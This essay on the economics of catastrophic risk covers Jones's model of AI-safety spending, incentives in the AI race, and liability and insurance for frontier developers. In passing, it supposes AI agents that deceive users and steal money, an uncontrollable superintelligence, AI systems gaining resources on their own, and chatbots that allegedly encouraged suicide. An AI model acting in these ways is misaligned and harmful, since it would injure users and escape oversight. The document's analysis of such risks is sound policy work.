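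**Sunstein's catastrophic harm principle** calls for special precautions against the worst cases, while still considering what the precautions cost. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) justifies it partly on the grounds that people fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses and that politicians tend to delay. The best guess is that safeguards for the microbe cost $1 billion a year and reduce the expected loss by $400 million, so they are worth buying only if society gives each dollar of catastrophic loss at least 2.5 times the weight of an ordinary dollar.

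Aversion to risk doesn't always justify such a high weight. A $1 trillion loss spread evenly over the world is only about 1% of yearly output, and with η at 2 in the utility function from Weitzman's model, the right weight is about 1.01. A weight of 2.5 would be right if the people affected lost about 60% of their consumption, as some farmers might. Sunstein's principle points in a sensible direction, but the regulator still has to choose how large the weight should be.

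**Break-even analysis** can be done without a best estimate of the chance of disaster. Safeguards are better than free use if that chance is above 1 in 800, and a ban is better than safeguards only if it is above 1 in 50. No expert puts it that high, so the regulator can reject a ban. The experts' estimates range from well below 1 in 800 to well above it, so the regulator can't use this method to decide whether to require safeguards. But it does show that the disagreement worth resolving is whether the chance is above 1 in 800, and a trial on isolated farms might resolve it.

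For some hazards, regulators can't estimate even a range of probabilities. Sunstein thinks such cases exist but are rare, and that regulators can usually set some limits on the probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) goes further and argues that rough, contested probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger, for example, had no large statistical trials to rely on. For most rules, a wide range and a break-even figure are more useful than a precise guess or no estimate at all.

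### What governments tell their analysts to do

The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House guidance on analysing regulations, relies mainly on expected values. For rules with effects above $1 billion a year, it requires a formal analysis of the probabilities. When an agency can't quantify an important benefit, the circular recommends break-even analysis. It also lets agencies consider waiting for better data, as Sunstein notes, but warns that delay has costs.

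The 2023 version of OMB's *Circular A-4* cut the discount rate to 2% and gave guidance on who gains and who loses from a rule, and on when agencies can count effects abroad, according to Columbia Law School. Counting foreign benefits could matter a great deal for a rule that prevents a pandemic. The circular also told agencies to consider whether a rule would slow innovation or reduce competition, which could weigh against regulating.

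*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes that the new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 but to most other final rules only from January 2025. President Trump's Executive Order 14192 revoked it that same month. In April 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) restored most of the 1992 version of the companion guidance on federal spending programmes, including its standard rate of 7%.

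The order also requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one. This can remove useless rules, but it limits the cost of regulations regardless of their benefits. Repeals usually require their own rulemaking. In July 2026, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* counted 345 rules in preparation with effects of at least $100 million a year, up from 243 in the spring 2025 agenda, and attributed the rise to deregulation.

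Critics dispute the accounting behind the repeals. *Phantom Deregulatory Savings* (Farber 2026) calls the savings that the Environmental Protection Agency expects from repealing major rules a "house of cards", and *Regulatory Blind Spots* (Farber 2026) argues that agencies overlook key benefits of the rules they are removing. *New OIRA Guidance Seeks Greater Public Participation in Review of Proposed Regulations* (Petersen 2026) reports that the most recent White House guidance, from July 2026, concerns public participation in regulatory reviews.

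The UK Treasury's Green Book, which covers both spending and regulation, also starts from expected values. It calls for break-even analysis using "switching values", the points at which a change in one input would reverse the recommendation. Its 3.5% discount rate falls gradually for effects more than 30 years away.

The Treasury attributes one percentage point of that rate to the chance that a catastrophe or other upheaval will wipe out a project's benefits. A programme to prevent such catastrophes would lower that chance, but the rate is fixed, so the programme gets no credit for the reduction.

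### What excess caution costs

Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity in the years after Fukushima. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power. They estimated the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly from deaths caused by air pollution.

To break even, the closures would have had to prevent one major accident every 67 years, which is worth €3 billion a year if each accident costs €200 billion. With about nine reactors closed, that means one accident per 600 reactor-years, around ten times the worldwide rate. The closures would be easier to justify if an accident cost far more than €200 billion, but on these figures they probably did more harm than good.

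The philosopher Jon Elster used worst-case reasoning to argue against nuclear power in 1983, and Gardiner used it against genetically modified crops in 2006. Sunstein says both examples now look "badly out of date". He still finds the reasoning useful, but it depends on knowing the alternatives, and Elster had dismissed solar and wind power as side options.

Strict rules can also protect existing companies. The 2023 circular warns that setting tougher standards for new facilities than for old ones can slow the adoption of new technology. If a new reactor has to meet a standard that a forty-year-old one doesn't, the owner has a reason to keep the old one running, even if the new one would be safer. An expensive licence can also keep out small competitors.

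The American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* blames the previous American licensing process for allowing only two reactors to start up in nearly 40 years. That count is correct only for the licensing route created in 1989. Two more reactors, at Watts Bar in Tennessee, started up in 1996 and 2016 under the older route. Cheap natural gas and slow growth in electricity demand also discouraged construction.

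The expected savings from Part 53 are modest. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* reports the NRC's estimate of $203 million at a 3% discount rate, or $152 million at 7%. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost more than $30 billion. Cheaper paperwork alone wouldn't have reduced that cost much, so the case against the old rules depends mainly on what they added to designs and construction times, which is harder to measure.

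Defenders of strict rules can also argue that some of the harm from excess caution after an accident results from the weak rules before it. By 2012 Japan had shut down all its reactors, including those the tsunami did not hit. Power companies burned more fossil fuel and raised prices. Matthew Neidell and colleagues found that people then used less heating and more of them died in very cold weather. A higher sea wall at Fukushima might have prevented those deaths as well as the meltdowns.

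## How much to spend on reducing catastrophic risk from AI

There is no accident record for AI systems that could kill everyone, so any estimate of what prevention is worth depends on judgements about the danger and how well prevention would work. In the best-known attempt, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones considers viruses designed with AI and a superintelligent AI that humans can't control. He concludes that the United States could usually justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce these risks. Like Shulman and Thornley, he counts only the benefits to people who are already alive.

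### Jones's formula

One person stands for the whole country and divides income between consumption and safety for a period of, say, ten years. At the end of the period AI either kills everyone or it doesn't, and more spending on safety makes the first outcome less likely. The person should keep spending until the last dollar of lost consumption equals the gain in expected future life:

safety spending ÷ consumption = a × risk × value of remaining life

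Here a is the same quantity as in Parson's budget rule, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million and yearly consumption of $56,000 per person, an average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption. For a rough answer, Jones sets a at 0.01 and the risk at 1%:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

In the full model, a changes with the amount spent. Jones assumes that money can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half:

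remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(years of GDP spent)

In Jones's model, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year when the period is ten years and η, the aversion to risk, is 2. It falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if the model includes one future generation as large as the present one.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from 0% to 100%, and the value of a statistical life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. Raising the maximum risk to 10% increased the average to 20.7%.

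The runs with no spending are those in which even the first dollar spent on safety buys less than a dollar's worth of expected life. Jones's approximate condition for this is:

R × T × W < 1

R is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years in the period, and W is the value of removing all of the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the main case W is about 0.6, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Spending is worthwhile because the product is above 1. The product would fall below 1 if the initial risk were 0.1%, or if spending a year's GDP removed only a tenth of the removable risk.

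### An apparent mistake in the costs

The T in that condition looks like a mistake. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs almost 1.6 years of GDP. By Jones's figures, removing all of the removable risk is worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP. This spending removes two-thirds of that risk, so its benefit is worth 0.4 of a year's GDP, much less than its cost.

The equations seem to include the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If all ten years of cost are included, T drops out of the condition, the product is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the best level of spending in the main case is zero. Even the first dollar, which does the most good, would buy only about 42 cents' worth of expected life.

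For a ten-year period, correcting the cost has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The large percentages therefore reappear at higher risks:

| Risk without safety spending | Yearly share of GDP, Jones's formula | Yearly share of GDP, all ten years of cost included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

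Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk is above about 2.4%. Most of Jones's main simulations, which stop at a 2% risk, would give zero.

The rough calculation shrinks too, but not to zero. At $10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3.3 quadrillion, and Parson's rule gives the total to spend over the whole period:

0.01 × 1% × $3.3 quadrillion = $330 billion

That is $33 billion a year for ten years, or about 0.1% of GDP. The two methods give different answers because they treat early spending differently. If a is constant, the first few billion dollars achieve far more than later billions. In Jones's full model, the first billion achieves barely more than the thousandth billion.

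### How large the risk is

Jones's 1% looks low compared with AI researchers' estimates. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 researchers in 2023, and the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. The averages were above 10%. Trout also cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who has put the chance of human extinction from AI within three decades at 10% to 20%.

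The survey figures can't be used directly in Jones's model, however, because the questions covered the permanent disempowerment of humanity as well as extinction, and had either no time limit or a 100-year one. A 10% risk spread evenly over a century is only about 1% per decade. Anyone who expects superintelligent AI soon would put much more of the risk in the next ten years, so the result depends on forecasts of AI progress as well as on the total risk. Expertise in building AI also doesn't make the respondents good at forecasting its effects on society.

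*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects instead that Jones and others assume a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from its developers', would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have to harm or help them. Analyzing those incentives could lower the estimated risk, but it wouldn't change the formula.

The value of a statistical life is also a less reliable measure when risks are high. A 10% risk over ten years is roughly 1 in 100 a year, ten times the level at which Parson expects the usual exchange rate between money and risk to stop holding. Basing the estimate on a single representative American ignores other differences between people. Poorer people would pay less for the same reduction in risk, and most of the people American spending would protect live abroad.

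### What the money would buy

Jones gives no evidence that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

It isn't clear that the field could use such sums either. One percent of American GDP is now more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), an interview with Jones for Stanford's business school. That would pay for 310,000 researchers at $1 million each a year, including computing. Some of the money could go to negotiating and enforcing treaties, for example, but Jones doesn't set out how to spend it, and nobody has published a costed list like Shulman and Thornley's for pandemics.

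A smaller programme is easier to defend. Suppose governments spent $10 billion a year on AI safety for ten years. Counting only American lives, the programme would break even if it lowered the risk by:

$100 billion ÷ $3.3 quadrillion = about 0.003 percentage points

That is 1/330 of a 1% risk, or about 0.003 percentage points. Jones's main assumptions imply a reduction of only about 0.001 percentage points, because under them early spending has so little advantage. This seems too pessimistic for a young field, where the most promising projects presumably get money first. But the case for spending depends on this judgment, which is a guess about research productivity.

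Newer economic models support spending more but don't settle how much. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that a rational person would give up substantial resources to reduce the risk and would sometimes prefer that nobody build the technology. It calls current safety efforts "vastly insufficient".

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that the threat of extinction also makes people more impatient, since they may not live to enjoy the benefits of prevention. A background risk of 1% a year lowers the value of a benefit 50 years away by about 40%. The effect is much smaller for protection needed within the next decade.

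*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) measures safety spending in computing power instead of GDP. At the start, a developer uses 50% of its computing power to build better models, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Moving some of the customers' share to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received over 18 months.

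A reduction of 11 percentage points would be worth far more than that price. But the 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted the effect of safety research to the same group's judgements. The two sets of assumptions differ enormously about how much safety work achieves, and there are no data to choose between them.

### What the world spends now

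The software engineer Stephen McAleese estimates that the world spent a little over $100 million in 2024 on reducing existential risk from AI, according to *Future-proofing*, a New York Times column reprinted by DT Next. His figure comes from grant databases, so it probably misses most of what AI companies spend on their own safety research. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI alone spent more than $5 billion on research and development that year. If 5% of that went to safety, it spent at least $250 million on safety, more than twice the grant total.

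Investment in AI is far larger than spending on reducing its catastrophic risks. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for the year, mostly for data centres. Tom's Hardware put their 2025 total at about $410 billion.

The corrected rough calculation gives $33 billion a year, which is more than 300 times the grant total but less than a twentieth of what those four companies planned to invest. Even if safety spending were ten times the grant total, it would be far below $33 billion, which suggests underinvestment if the first few billion dollars would be even moderately effective. The comparison with data centres is weaker evidence, because companies build them to earn revenue and their cost has no fixed relation to the right safety budget.

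### Whether to take the risk at all

The spending model assumes that someone will build advanced AI whatever happens. An earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), examines whether anyone should. Suppose AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it brings a 1% chance of extinction. A year of life is currently worth about six years of consumption, so the risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gained from growth. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the risk then offsets the entire gain.

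How long people should use the AI depends on η. If η is 1, they should use it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If η is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% total risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, because the risk costs 12% of consumption.

Jones then treats the risk as a single gamble at the moment people adopt the AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting:

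| Aversion to risk, η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When η is above 1, well-being has an upper limit, so even infinite wealth adds little to a life that is already comfortable. Longer lives matter much more, because a lower death rate directly offsets the risk of dying in a catastrophe. In the model, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and that assumption accounts for most of the risk in the last column.

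These limits apply to a choice between taking the gamble now and never taking it. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be better if safety research can lower the risk first. A 4% risk that is acceptable for η of 2 is still a poor choice if a few years of work would cut the risk to 1%. Jones also counts extinction as no worse than the sum of the individual deaths, so anyone who considers it worse would accept less risk.

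### Whether to go slower or faster

Waiting can also show whether a technology is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that industries can adopt one at a time. It may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some of the industries that have adopted it by then won't be able to stop using it.

In the paper's example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and if it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Industries should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where it could do the least damage. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

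A more powerful technology should be adopted more slowly because its misuse does more damage. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of them. In the model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

The result depends on people learning about the danger at the same rate whether or not they use the technology. If they mostly learn by using it, some early adoption in low-risk industries is worthwhile. The model is also of little use for studying an AI that is dangerous before anyone adopts it, while its developer is still training or testing it.

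*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster technological progress can reduce the total risk of extinction. Suppose today's technology brings a 1% chance of extinction each year, and later technology will end the danger. The total risk is about 33% if the dangerous stage lasts 40 years, and about 18% if faster progress shortens it to 20. If progress stops, the yearly risk continues and extinction is eventually certain.

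Growth also makes people richer, and richer people will give up more consumption for safety. Yearly risk could therefore rise at first and then fall as the world develops. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in a later version that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

The argument requires that a safer stage exists, and the philosopher David Thorstad has criticised others for assuming this without much defence. The argument also applies to technology as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective measures improve at a fixed pace and faster progress elsewhere makes extinction certain. Speeding up AI without speeding up safety research could have a similar effect.

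Another condition is that the danger depends on how long people live with a technology. If instead each new AI model creates a risk when a company trains it, reaching that model sooner doesn't change the total risk. Slowing down would reduce this kind of risk only if people used the extra time to make the next model safer. Gan's scenario includes both kinds of risk. Keeping the monthly risk at roughly 1% without delaying any advance by more than a year would require safety research to be at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

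The case for slowing AI is strongest when the delay allows more safety work or reveals dangers in time to act on them. A pause that does neither may only prolong the risk from AI systems already in use.

### Why developers may spend too little

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have little commercial reason to pay for safety research that also protects everyone else. Each would rather let a rival pay for it. Trout notes that research findings spread to competitors more easily than most other assets, and that the most ambitious safety research has high upfront costs.

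Safety work can also reduce a developer's market share. A developer that delays a model for three months of testing loses sales and may lose its lead, while people everywhere share the benefit of lower risk. In the Stanford interview, Jones compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Each company can reason that it should stay in the race because its rivals will go ahead anyway and it would be more careful than they are.

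Competition encourages some kinds of safety research. Customers want models that don't invent facts, so a company that solves this problem can sell more. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such advantage. Trout points to reports of companies rushing tests for dangerous capabilities. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI, but it later disbanded the team responsible. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 70% of respondents wanted safety research to have higher priority. This evidence suggests neglect, but it doesn't show how much more the companies should spend.

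*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed and a catastrophe becomes more likely. If the market is large enough, companies race even though the expected value of winning is negative, presumably because losing to a rival would be worse. Having fewer developers might therefore improve safety, although a merger could also cause the usual harms of weaker competition.

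*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players in a simplified AI race were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. The players weren't running companies, but the result fits the worry that one developer's shortcuts encourage others.

More money for safety research might not end a race between AI companies. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop a technology that becomes dangerous when it gets too far ahead of safety research. Both can race at full speed even if safety research advances almost as fast as the technology can. Each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and public funding for research doesn't change that by itself.

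## Liability, insurance and safety law for frontier AI

Liability increases what an AI company stands to lose if it races ahead and causes a disaster, at least for harm it can afford to pay for, whereas public funding for safety research does not. Victims can already sue AI developers under tort law, the rules on compensation for harm, but courts have only begun to decide how it applies to AI.

### What victims can sue for now

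In the United States, a victim can argue that a developer was negligent or that it sold a defective product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue both kinds of claim against Character.AI, whose chatbot had talked with her son before his suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. The parties settled in January 2026, before the case reached a jury.

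Many similar suits have followed. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) mentions seven families who sued in November 2025, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, as Florida had in June. Tech Policy Press reported that the company also faced more than a dozen private suits. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. OpenAI points to its protections for young users.

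These cases will test whether a chatbot's answers can make it a defective product, and when its developer is responsible for what a user does next. In November 2026, according to Claims Journal, a group of nonprofits asked a court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to stop five companies from developing more advanced models. Courts rarely intervene before the feared harm has happened.

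A catastrophe would raise harder questions about causation. If a terrorist group used a model to design a virus, the developer could argue that the group's crime caused the deaths. Courts can reject that argument if the crime was foreseeable, and developers have published many warnings about this kind of misuse.

The developer might also not be liable for much of the loss. In negligence cases, American courts generally don't award damages for lost income to plaintiffs who suffered no injury or property damage. Suppose an AI-assisted cyberattack ruins $2 billion of equipment and costs other businesses $100 billion in lost sales. The developer might owe nothing for the lost sales, in which case even a very rich company would be liable for only about 2% of the harm.

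### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, published a prospectus for its planned public share sale on October 26, 2026. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Insurers may also lack the expertise to insure against such an incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

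Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that the company discloses its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Companies list many remote risks in a prospectus, partly so that shareholders can't complain later that nobody warned them. The warning is therefore weak evidence about how likely a disaster is, but better evidence about Anthropic's insurance.

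Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover even an ordinary lawsuit, a copyright case that settled for $1.5 billion, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit.

Anthropic could still pay for a large accident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its money on hand at $131 billion. In the earlier example of a firm with a 0.1% yearly risk of causing $1 trillion of harm, a $100 million precaution was worth its cost to the firm only if it had at least $200 billion under strict liability, or $100 billion under negligence. Counting only cash, a company as rich as Anthropic would therefore take the precaution under negligence but not under strict liability.

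Cash is an imperfect measure of what the company could lose. Its owners would also lose the value of the business, which gives them more reason to be careful. But Mowshowitz reports that the company has committed to buy about $800 billion of computing power, and in a bankruptcy its suppliers could compete with victims for the money. These considerations hardly matter for a loss as large as the $16 trillion estimate for COVID-19, because $131 billion would cover less than 1% of it.

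### Why insurers are pulling back

Many business insurance policies did not mention AI, so insurers could owe money for AI-related harm that they had never priced into their premiums. Trout reports that some insurers are now excluding such harm, leaving a gap that specialist insurers and start-ups hope to fill. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

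Large AI developers have struggled to buy enough insurance. EconoFact cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI couldn't get as much as it might need for potential lawsuits. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Insurers have little data on AI accidents, and a flaw in one widely used model could harm thousands of customers at once.

Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that cover for AI catastrophes would cost 6% to 10% of the maximum payout each year, if the maximum were a few hundred million dollars. Ordinary cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%. Trout expects that insurers would probably refuse to sell cover with a maximum payout above about $500 million.

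Insurers often aim to pay out about half of their premiums in claims. A 10% premium would therefore match a total loss about once every 20 years. More likely, the insurers don't know the odds and would be charging extra for that uncertainty.

Excluding AI from general business policies can be useful, because businesses then have to buy separate cover, which gives some insurer a reason to study the risk. But Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, warns that businesses may adopt AI more slowly without cover. A hospital that couldn't insure against a diagnostic tool's mistakes might not use it, even if it would save lives.

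### Weil's proposal

In a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, Gabriel Weil set out a plan to make liability deter disasters that no company could pay for. It has three main steps:

1. Developers would be strictly liable for harm arising from the dangerous and unpredictable features of their most capable systems. Victims wouldn't have to show which safety test a careful developer would have run.
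2. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and the required amount would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would need far more cover than one that could only write advertisements.
3. Courts would add punitive damages in smaller cases to account for larger disasters that nobody could insure. The extra damages would be highest where the smaller accident had the same causes as the feared catastrophe.

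The choice of cases in the third step matters a great deal. Suppose a developer creates $1 billion a year of expected harm that it could never pay for. Once a year, on average, one of its AI agents deceives its user and steals money, and ten times a year its chatbot gives harmful medical advice. Only the deception comes from a weakness that could also lead to a catastrophe.

If courts spread the $1 billion evenly over all 11 cases, each would carry about $91 million in extra damages. The developer could then save $909 million a year by fixing the medical advice, without making a catastrophe any less likely. If courts charged the whole amount for the deception case, the developer would have a strong reason to fix the deception.

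This approach can't cover the full risk of extinction. Spreading Jones's 1% risk evenly over ten years, and counting only American lives, gives an expected loss of:

0.1% a year × $3.3 quadrillion = $3.3 trillion a year

No set of companies could pay that, so courts would have to charge less than the full expected harm or bankrupt the industry. The method is more useful for disasters that cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, although American limits on punitive damages would still be an obstacle.

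Strict liability may also discourage useful AI. Suppose a model brings society $10 billion in benefits, of which its developer earns $2 billion, and causes $3 billion of expected harm even with the right precautions. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose $1 billion and would withdraw the model, although society would be $7 billion better off with it. The developer would keep selling the model under a negligence rule, because it would not be liable for the harm if it took those precautions.

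A government could correct this by paying developers a subsidy for the wider benefits, but it would have to estimate those benefits. The problem is less serious when the main risk is a catastrophe, because bankruptcy already limits how much of the harm a developer pays for.

### What Schwarcz and Wolff learned from cyber insurance

The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff argued in 2025 that cyber insurance gives reason to doubt that insurers will make AI safe. According to Trout, their main objection is that insurers will struggle to tell a safe AI company from a dangerous one. Premiums would then depend on easily checked facts, such as a company's size and industry. Insurers would probably also exclude the worst outcomes from coverage.

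Trout concedes that pricing will be hard but points out that a government agency would struggle too, since most of the expertise is inside AI companies. An insurer can also refuse to cover a company that lacks a particular protection, as cyber insurers do when a company doesn't require a second login step. Even a crude premium can deter some risky activity. If insurers charge more when a company puts its AI into more hospitals and power stations, the company may expand more slowly.

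Slower expansion is a benefit, but as with cyber insurance, a crude premium wouldn't reward a developer for running better tests. Schwarcz and Wolff's objection therefore applies fully to risk that depends on how a developer trains and checks its models, unless the insurer can learn enough to judge that work.

In Trout's case studies, insurers handled dangers they had identified, such as nuclear accidents, fairly well, even with few past losses. They were unprepared for the September 11 attacks and the long business closures of COVID-19. AI could cause both kinds of loss, through familiar scenarios such as an attack on a power grid and through harms that no insurer has anticipated.

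There is some evidence from pollution that insurance's effect on safety depends on the size of the risk. The studies Trout reviews suggest that insurance against frequent, small spills can make companies less careful, while insurance against large oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to reduce harm. Trout concludes that an insurance requirement for AI should focus on catastrophes and leave everyday mistakes to ordinary policies. Such a rule would also avoid burdening thousands of small businesses that use AI.

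Insurers may also protect their customers in court instead of preventing accidents. Under negligence, a company that follows common industry practice usually avoids liability, so an insurer that covers the whole industry might prefer that practice to stay cheap and undemanding. Trout favours strict liability partly for this reason, because better lawyers can do less to reduce the payout under it.

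### Designs for pooling the risk

No insurer currently offers enough cover for an AI catastrophe, so reformers have proposed several ways to pool the risk or at least measure it:

| Design | Who pays | Who monitors developers | Who pays above the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsory cover through a mutual | Developers, through premiums | The mutual and its engineers | The developer, then victims or the government |
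| Shared liability | Other developers, if one can't pay | The other developers | Victims or the government |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, who receive yearly payments from developers | Auditors who compile a safety index | The developer, then victims or the government |
| Government indemnity | Government, funded by compulsory fees | Experts whose risk estimates set the fees | Taxpayers, if the fees fall short |
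| Disaster scenarios | Nobody, because they provide only estimates | Nobody | No cover at any level |

**Compulsory cover through a mutual.** Trout would require only the few most advanced developers to buy insurance, and only for named catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover, and the policy couldn't exclude biological, chemical or nuclear harm, or attacks on infrastructure. A developer couldn't meet the requirement with a captive insurer that it alone owned.

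Trout prefers that the developers form a mutual insurer, which would return any surplus to them and could borrow their engineers. If the developers refused, the government could make existing insurers provide the cover jointly, probably at a higher price. Trout expects either arrangement to be a monopoly.

The cover is small compared with the worst cases. A precaution that halved a 0.1% yearly risk of a $1 trillion disaster would save the mutual only $1 million a year in expected claims, because it pays at most $2 billion. Its owners would be unlikely to vote to spend $100 million a year on that precaution, though they would have more reason to if it also prevented smaller accidents. The developer would remain liable above the limit, so the insurance would add to its existing incentives.

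*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, also proposes a mutual, which would enforce standards, arrange for companies to review one another's incidents and pool safety research. The article argues that courts are too slow, and that most cases are settled without an expert investigation of what went wrong. A mutual could investigate accidents whether or not anyone sued, which would be valuable in an industry with so little experience of them.

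All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which Dattani and Kvist founded, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. The incentives they describe are real, but this interest is a reason to give less weight to their confidence that insurers can manage the risk.

**Shared liability.** Another plan would make frontier developers pay part of any damages that one of them owed but couldn't pay. This would give companies a reason to monitor their rivals and might lead them to form a mutual insurer voluntarily, as many large American law firms have done (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). The plan closely resembles the second layer of the Price-Anderson system.

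If five developers each had $100 billion, the plan would raise the money available for victims from $100 billion to $500 billion. But a $1 trillion disaster would bankrupt all five, including the four that had been careful. Price-Anderson avoids this by capping each reactor's contribution. A similar cap of $10 billion for AI developers would protect the careful ones but reduce the total to $140 billion, with $100 billion from the developer at fault and $10 billion from each of the other four.

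**Catastrophe bonds.** The proposal by Reti and Weil in AI Frontiers would bring in outside investors, who would lose money if a defined AI disaster happened. An independent index would rate each developer's safety, and safer developers would pay investors less. The authors assume an expected loss of 2% a year and, because the risk is so uncertain, add four to six times that amount:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

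If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. The authors think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

Few developers would buy such bonds voluntarily, because they would pay five to seven times the expected loss for protection worth less than 1% of Anthropic's cash. Regulators would probably have to require the bonds. The safety incentive would also be weak at first, because on $100 million of cover the difference between a 10% and a 14% rate is only $4 million a year.

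One proposal is a two-stage payment rule meant to balance speed and accuracy. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access on its own to more than a set amount of resources, would move money into escrow until a court confirmed liability.

They also argue that a lack of buyers for the bonds would suggest the risk was higher than developers assumed. But investors might stay away only because they disliked a risk they couldn't measure, especially since an AI disaster would probably also lower the value of their technology shares.

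**Government backing.** At a 5% cost of capital, private cover for a 0.1% annual risk of a $1 trillion loss would cost about $51 billion a year. A government could charge close to the expected loss of $1 billion a year. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025) proposes three layers of cover: compulsory private insurance first, then an industry pool for recurring losses, then federal reinsurance for the rarest events.

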